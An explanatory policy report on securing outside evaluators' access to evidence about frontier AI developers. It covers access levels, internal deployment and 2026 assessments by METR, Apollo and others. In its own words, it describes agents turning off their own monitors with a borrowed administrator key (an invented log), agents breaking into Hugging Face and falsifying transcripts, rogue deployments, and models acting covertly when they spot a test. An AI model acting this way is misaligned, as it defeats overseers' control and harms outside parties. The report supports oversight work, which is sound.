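# Guaranteed external access to evidence about frontier AI systems

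## What does it mean to guarantee outsiders access to evidence about frontier AI?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the group of frontier developers changes as the technology advances.

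These companies make many claims about safety, but regulators, insurers, customers and researchers can check few of them for themselves. For example, a developer may say that its new model gives little help to someone building a biological weapon, that its safeguards withstand attempts to break them, or that staff monitor the AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) working inside the company. The developer holds the logs, documents and unreleased models that would show whether such claims are true, and it mostly decides what to show, to whom and for how long.

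A guarantee of access would take part of that decision away from the developer. An *evidence channel* is a route by which facts about a developer's systems or conduct reach someone outside it, such as tests on a model, activity logs, interviews with staff, or readings of the power a data centre draws. An *evaluator* is an outside person or organisation that tests the systems or examines the developer's practices. *Custody* is the power to read, copy, alter, release or destroy stored evidence, and whoever has that power is the *custodian*. The *guaranteed minimum*, or baseline, is a set of evidence channels that the parties agree on in advance and that a developer may not close on its own, though it can always show more.

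Guaranteed access is still mostly a proposal. According to Brundage and colleagues, when developers show outsiders non-public material today, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The companies' own policies also leave them discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's commitments to use them "as appropriate". A guaranteed minimum would replace such phrases with a list of the access developers must provide.

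### Why a claim is not yet evidence

Suppose a developer announces that its model has no hidden objective, meaning no aim it pursues while appearing to do what users ask. The company has run thousands of tests and found no sign of one. The results are evidence of how the model behaves under test, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that they cannot establish this claim, because a model that hid such an objective during the tests would produce the same results as a model that never had one.

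A little probability shows why. Let H be the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective and conceals it, and N the hypothesis that it has none. After a clean set of tests:

odds of H against N = earlier odds × P(clean record | H) / P(clean record | N)

If the concealment works perfectly, a clean record is as likely under H as under N. The fraction then equals 1, so even a thousand clean tests would not change the odds. Real concealment may be imperfect, in which case the tests provide some evidence, but nobody can tell how much from the clean record alone. The worry has some basis in how models behave. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, warns that some can distinguish a test from real use and adapt their behaviour to it.

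Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance *fragile* when an independent party cannot reproducibly check the claim under comparable conditions, or when the test results do not justify what the developer asserts. A fragile claim may well be true. Their criticism is limited to high-stakes claims that something is absent from a model. Ordinary testing is often good enough to bound a model's demographic bias, and it can show that a model has a capability by having it complete a task.

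Looking inside the model might help with those. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers using a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99 per cent of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. This required access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators lack under current regulation. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that such methods are too immature to close the gap alone.

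Incentives are a separate problem, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders with only public information cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The industry accepts a role for outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which frontier developers set up, describes assessments in which external parties examine a safety claim using methods they choose themselves.

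### How deep an evaluator can look

With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and study the outputs. *Grey-box* access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's inner workings, such as the activations of some neurons. *White-box* access gives the evaluator full access to the system, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and lets them train it further. These definitions come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which also defines *outside-the-box* access as access to information about how a developer built and deployed the system.

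The term "grey-box access" is not used consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is written for people who investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong. Its grey-box investigator has the logs, instructions and tool records of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. A contract that promised only "grey-box access" could therefore mean access to neurons or to logs, which are used to answer quite different questions.

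Their running example, also invented, shows how deeper access helps identify the cause of an incident. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can test whether somebody poisoned its training data. The firm that deployed it can compare logs, instructions and retrieved documents, but cannot inspect the model's internals. A regulator who arrives afterwards with black-box access sees the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause with much less confidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that, in testing before any incident, black-box access with little information and little time supports only basic assurance.

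Evaluators need records as well as deep access. Even full access to today's model will not show them what an agent did last March unless someone recorded it.

### Four guarantees and one invented log

Access to evidence depends on whether the developer makes a record, whether the record survives, whether an outsider can reach it, and whether the outsider may report what it shows. The developer could guarantee each of these separately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly divide investigations into stages of collection, preservation, analysis, and reporting.

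Here is an invented log from one night at an invented developer. An AI agent is repairing code on the company's training cluster.

| Time | Who | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:11 | Agent 17 | Requests permission to change monitoring settings | Denied |
| 02:13 | Agent 17 | Finds and tries an administrator's key | Key works |
| 02:14 | Agent 17 | Turns off the monitor on its own session | Monitor off |
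| 06:40 | Engineer | Turns the monitor back on | No incident report |

Three months later the developer states publicly that its monitors covered all agent activity that spring. An evaluator sets out to check.

Suppose first that the company's software stores the messages agents send to staff but not the commands they run. Then the table above would not exist, and a right of access could not create it. This failure is realistic. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that some of the most revealing evidence in an AI system, such as the exact input the model had when it acted, exists only briefly, and that operators rarely save it.

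The software might instead write the log but delete it after thirty days to save storage. This can happen without bad faith, although a custodian with something to hide could delete the log on purpose, or remove only the line for 02:14. The model has to survive as well as the log. If the developer has since replaced the model without keeping the old version, the evaluator can read what Agent 17 did but cannot rerun it to find out why.

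In another version, the log is intact in the company's archive, but the evaluator only has an account for testing the released model. No matter how many questions she asks that model, she won't learn what happened that night. The developer might offer her a written summary instead, but that would be another claim she'd need evidence to check.

Finally, she may read all four lines but be unable to tell anyone what she found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on research into early audits, many of which were called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. A right to report findings does not have to include a right to publish the log. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers keep a narrow right to redact sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps editorial control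 and tells readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

In every version, people outside the company see a statement that the monitors worked and nothing that contradicts it. Only some of these failures can be repaired. A court, a new law or a change of management may still open a locked archive or free an evaluator to speak, but nobody can recover a log that was never made or has been destroyed. This is a reason to settle early how records will be made and preserved, even where the parties still disagree about who may see them.

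### Correctness and completeness

Verifying a declaration means checking both its *correctness* and its *completeness*. A declaration is correct if what the party declared is true, and complete if the party declared everything it should have. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2013), describes a right and an obligation to verify both.

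In the invented log, correctness is easier to check than completeness. The evaluator can pick the line for 02:14 and compare it with the monitor's own record, or check whether the key server registered a login a minute before. To check completeness, she has to find out whether there was also an Agent 18, or a second cluster whose logs the developer never mentioned. She cannot learn that from the four lines, so she needs some independent measure of how much there was to declare, and usually a good deal of help. The IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the inspected state cooperates closely.

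*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. To check declared uses of AI chips, inspectors would confirm that the developer accurately reported how its models and outputs were produced and what properties the models have. To rule out undeclared uses, they would account for all the work done in known data centres and then look for hidden ones. Power meters could help with the accounting. As a hypothetical example, if the readings suggest that a data centre did 100 units of work and the declared jobs explain only 80, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 20.

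Baker and colleagues are concerned with treaties between states and with computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Many of the devices they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Even if the devices worked, they would miss Agent 17's three actions, which used almost no computing. A complete account of chip use is different from a complete set of logs, so a baseline would have to specify which one it requires.

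### Why internal use matters

Completeness is hardest to establish for *internal use*, meaning a developer's use of its own models in research, testing and operations, whether or not it has released them. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, and the company cannot stop most of this. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model kept inside the company produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

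"None" is a little too strong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Charnock and colleagues discuss. The break-in left traces on another company's servers, which Agent 17's night would not have done. Staff also leak, companies like to boast, and they face commercial pressure to sell what they have built, all of which participants mentioned in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Even so, of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts from a small sample.

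Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before the public sees it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic was using an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Internal models can also be riskier than the ones customers use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and systems with permission to change the company's code or start training runs. The work of such systems shapes the models the company later releases to the public.

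The scope of a guarantee depends on how it defines internal use. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out a publicly sold model that also writes the developer's training code or runs its safety tests. They instead include any model that does this kind of work inside the company. Their definition is safer for a guaranteed minimum, because under Kwon and Casper's a developer could take a system out of scope by selling access to it.

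Regulation has so far focused on products. Kwon and Casper examined California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, and a proposed US federal law, and found three gaps.

One concerns scope. The two state laws require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The federal bill would forbid non-compliant deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that remains in that custody.

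Another is timing, because internal systems have no release date that fixes a version. A developer might assess a model in January, retrain it daily through February and connect it to new tools, and have a substantially different system by March. If the developer judged each change immaterial, it would not have to disclose their combined effect until the next scheduled report.

The last gap is in the information regulators receive. California and New York call for confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk, but not for the underlying test data, and they provide no way to check the summaries against that data. In the EU, detailed reports on a model are due when the developer places it on the market. For a purely internal system, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. Some of the laws and bills let officials demand more, but officials have to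 know that a system exists before they can ask about it, and with internal systems they often don't. New York's registration duty covers the names of developers but not the models they run in-house.

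## What evidence do outsiders get today, and who can withdraw it?

Regulators see little of what happens inside frontier developers, so most outside knowledge of internal systems comes from arrangements the developers agreed to. The most familiar is testing before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outside laboratories test early versions of its models since GPT-4, using methods the laboratories choose. Charnock and colleagues note that these evaluators typically work through an API, a connection for sending a model inputs from outside the company, and see little of the systems around the model.

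The developer also decides how long outside evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can do little except decide which terms to accept. The lost day is publicly known because SecureBio was at least able to publish the conditions it worked under.

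Somebody has to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from inside the company, and outsiders started doing this in 2026. SecureBio would not have learned much about that monitoring from more time with Astra.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, an employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models) spent three weeks *red-teaming* (deliberately attacking to find weaknesses) part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

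The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One caused the software to mislabel some agents' activity, which made a monitor much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with access only to the released model could hardly have found it. This is probably the best evidence so far that internal access is worth the effort.

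The exercise was small, with one person examining one part of the monitoring for three weeks. METR published the results with sensitive details removed. A member of Anthropic's staff had suggested the exercise, so it shows more about what a willing developer can offer than about what a reluctant one would allow.

### Four developers and a silent exit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast capabilities were improving. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March.

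METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against shutdown attempts. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. This time the four developers had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

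METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. A company could redact or anonymise facts about itself, and METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report.

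Because companies could leave silently, the published report would look the same if a fifth developer had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn. A reader therefore can't treat the participants as a fair sample of the industry, since a company with bad results has the most reason to leave. METR offered this exit because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It acknowledges that, for the same reason, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but also says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

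### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a much narrower investigation.

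Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, began a planned two-day visit to OpenAI's premises on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited the three back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of these visits.

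The extra days gave the investigators more complete evidence. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 *transcripts*, the records of what individual agents did and reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them a poor basis for judging how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board on which the attack took shape. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To test how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that their records captured a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there.

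They concluded from this material that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They would have had to write their report from less than a quarter of the transcripts if OpenAI had not invited them back.

#### What the investigators could not reach

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside the company from rerunning the model. OpenAI described the model as locked away rather than deleted, so a later investigator might still be able to test it.

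The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset, and OpenAI supplied several. The investigators also asked to speak with researchers working on the incident, and talked to nine in some depth.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but both fell outside the scope. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel, adds that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The agreement left out whether OpenAI should have caught the problem sooner, an obvious question for an outsider. It also excluded the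 effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

The investigators were also limited by how much they could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and three people could not read over a thousand of them in six days. They gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the speed at which they could use the model tenfold between the first visit and the last. METR says these agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model misled the investigators about what it had read.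 Some agents had also experimented with falsifying their transcripts.

So OpenAI controlled the evidence and also supplied most of the resources for reading it. This would be a problem even if the company acted in good faith, because an investigator given less computing power would have read less, however many files OpenAI handed over.

#### Who decided what the public could read

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version and withheld the rest, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the withheld passages. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR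 states at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

METR took no payment for the work beyond the free credits. But the investigators write that while drafting and negotiating redactions, they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls. They stand by their findings. Because a company can decline the next investigation, it has some influence over the current one, even if it never mentions this.

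### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the pledge as giving third-party evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Amodei's reason was that such evaluators are key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they claim to follow. The commitment was unilateral, so it did not depend on what competitors did.

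Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September with a pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Accounts differ slightly on how far his pledge went. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat it as a commitment to the same step as Amodei's, while Charnock and colleagues attribute an ongoing arrangement only to Anthropic. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right, but these statements were not promises of access.

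Both pledges promised evaluators access, but neither gave them the power to halt a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". CNBC (2026) listed funding, the level of access and the reporting structure among the questions the pledges left unanswered.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in mid-September that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed this relationship. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded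 evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October it was still in talks with METR and other nonprofits about piloting "elements" of embedded evaluation.

OpenAI began by publishing its own view of how assessments should work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported four priority areas and seven principles. One principle is that the developer should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Such a delay makes sense when a report describes an exploitable security weakness, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that a public statement was false.

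### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, before announcing its assessors, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators.

Balesni wrote publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed the two men's characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

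Outsiders cannot tell from these statements what the employees shared or which rule they broke. The accounts may be compatible. If a company's policy forbids staff to pass sensitive information to evaluators without approval, an employee fired for doing so has broken the policy and has also lost his job over his contact with evaluators. The dispute would then be about whether the policy was reasonable and whether OpenAI applied it fairly.

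Whichever account is right, the episode is relevant to interviews as a source of evidence. Staff can tell an evaluator which logs exist, which tests the company dropped and where to look next. They'll be less willing to if they think talking could end their career, and an evaluator can't tell how many decided to keep quiet.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

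**Apollo Research** has the most detailed public terms of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models attempt to do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The team will see selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. It plans to publish two reports.

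**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It may sample saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run, and will set its own priorities within it. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. That proposal called for access to code and infrastructure, ideally as much as an employee studying similar questions would have.

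**Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training. It has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

**Goodfire** will study the internals of models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on the company's claims.

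#### How the Apollo terms would work in practice

The restrictions would matter in a case like the one in the previous section's invented log. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI wants to tell Apollo that an agent disabled its own monitor one night.

If an OpenAI staff member is not on the company's approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, NPR reported. Apollo can publish what she says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has its own evidence, such as a log. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. If it declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

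Some of this protects the evidence as well as the company. An engineer can be mistaken, and a confirmation rule keeps rumours out of a public report. OpenAI is also not allowed to demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the engineer has to identify herself to her employer at the first step, a few weeks after it dismissed colleagues in a dispute about contact with evaluators, so she might reasonably decide not to come forward.

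#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers doubt that OpenAI's new safety program is enough, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams.

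OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He is right on the published terms, since most of these assessors, unlike ordinary employees, cannot message a colleague without asking permission. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The access is still broader than what METR had in August, when it could not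 query the main model and was investigating a period of less than three weeks.

### The position in December 2026

OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors, and their main findings are still to come. If Apollo's team started in November, its four months will end around March 2027. Anthropic has named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and has discussed pilots with METR and others. Amodei's pledge of permanent access will take years to test. Altman has only partly fulfilled his.

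Outsiders can see considerably more than they could at the start of the year, but they still need an invitation from the developer. The main exception is evidence that a developer's systems leave outside the company. Hugging Face kept its own records of the break-in, which OpenAI could not delete, and METR could compare OpenAI's stated end date for the attack with Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off.

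| Channel | Example from 2026 | Who controls what becomes public | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | SecureBio's four days with Astra | Varies; some evaluators publish in full | The developer, by offering little time or none |
| Red-teaming of internal monitoring | Three weeks at Anthropic | The evaluator publishes, with sensitive details removed | The developer, by not inviting evaluators |
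| Joint assessment of several developers | The Frontier Risk Report | The evaluator writes; each company approves its own non-public facts | Each company, silently, before it approves those facts |
| Incident investigation | Six days at OpenAI | The investigators write; OpenAI could redact non-public material | The developer, by not extending the visit |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Accenture's Faculty staff | No common reporting standard | Anthropic, which also pays for the work |
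| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Apollo's four-month project | Apollo writes; OpenAI may request redactions, but not for being unfavourable | OpenAI, by withholding material or not renewing the project |
| Conversations with staff | Apollo's interviews at OpenAI | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or evidence of its own | OpenAI, by limiting who may talk; staff, by keeping quiet |
| Records held by an affected company | Hugging Face's account of the break-in | The affected company | The affected company, not the developer |

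## Which kinds of evidence should a guaranteed minimum include?

Developers and evaluators negotiated each 2026 access arrangement separately, so SecureBio got four days with a model while Apollo Research got four months inside a company. Researchers have proposed deciding more systematically what outsiders should see, by defining levels of access to a model, defining levels of confidence that an audit can give, or listing the parts of a company that most need examining.

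### Levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. A developer can limit what evaluators may do with the model, what they learn about it, and how much time they have. The paper combines these limits into three access levels.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers and raw reasoning. She can also test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and a helpful-only version, and she can switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The developer describes the training data in outline, shares the standing instructions it gives the model, and explains its safeguards. She has at least 20 business days.

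AL2 lets an evaluator train the model further on her own data and see its log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model reveals a dangerous step in one answer out of a thousand. An evaluator who can only read answers may need thousands to notice this. Log-probabilities help her estimate the chance more directly. AL2 also has the developer explain in detail how it ran its own tests.

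AL3 gives her the model's internal activity, the safety filters themselves, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full test reports. She would need more than 20 days to use all of this.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to provide "appropriate" access without defining the term, and the three levels are an attempt to define it. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers. As of January 2026, its authors knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Even AL1 would give evaluators far more time than SecureBio had with Astra.

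More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. Documents about a model are unlikely to reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), and an evaluator with four days will not finish reviewing a breakdown of the training data.

### Levels of confidence in a company

Brundage and colleagues start from what an auditor should be able to conclude about the company as a whole. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, she accepts most of what the company tells her. At AAL-2, she spends months gathering her own evidence from log samples, interviews across several departments and partial access to the model's internals. At AAL-3, she stays for years and may examine anything. At AAL-4, which takes its standard from arms control, she assumes that the company may be cheating with great skill.

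| Level | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible when (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | The company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
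| AAL-3 | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume large investments that may not have happened. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Apollo's project at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and training data, but it covers one set of questions rather than the company's practices in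 general.

The similar names are easy to confuse. AAL-1 includes the scores used to compute log-probabilities, but the access-level scheme doesn't include those scores until AL2. A contract that promised "level one" access would therefore need to specify the scheme.

### Parts of the company to examine

Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas. *Internal agent monitoring* covers whether the company would notice harmful behaviour by its agents and act on it in time. *Security controls and permissions* should restrain an agent when monitoring fails, and include a sandbox (a sealed environment for running the agent) and limits on the passwords and tools it can use. *Model alignment* covers whether models pursue the aims their developers intend, both during and after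 training.

Evaluators would draw on infrastructure, personnel and documentation, and check each against the others. Infrastructure includes the monitoring software and the sandboxes, which evaluators could attack to find weaknesses. They would get the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer would have to give a specific reason to refuse any further request, which reverses the usual position.

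This proposal is the closest of the three to a negotiated minimum. The developer and the evaluator would agree beforehand on access rights, the handling of secrets, independence, legal protection and a procedure for requesting more access. But each developer would still negotiate separately with its own evaluator, so a reluctant company could insist on weaker terms.

The proposals agree that testing a finished model through an API is not enough. But Jacob Charnock led two of the papers and Stephen Casper co-wrote all three, so this is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing, also co-wrote the assurance levels proposal. The case for each kind of evidence therefore has to rest on what it can show rather than on the proposals' agreement.

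### Model testing

Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous capability. They are less able to prove that it lacks one, because a more skilful evaluator might have elicited the capability and no one can try every possible input. Tests also reveal little about how the company uses the model.

Testing is a relatively small burden for developers, who have to supervise the evaluators and perhaps adjust a release date. Deeper access carries more risk, because log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers.

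The bigger difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages of o3's reasoning that identified a possible test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have considerably understated how often it otherwise acted covertly. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it involved editing the model's reasoning.

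Evaluators also cannot rely on models to mention that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness expressed in the reasoning.

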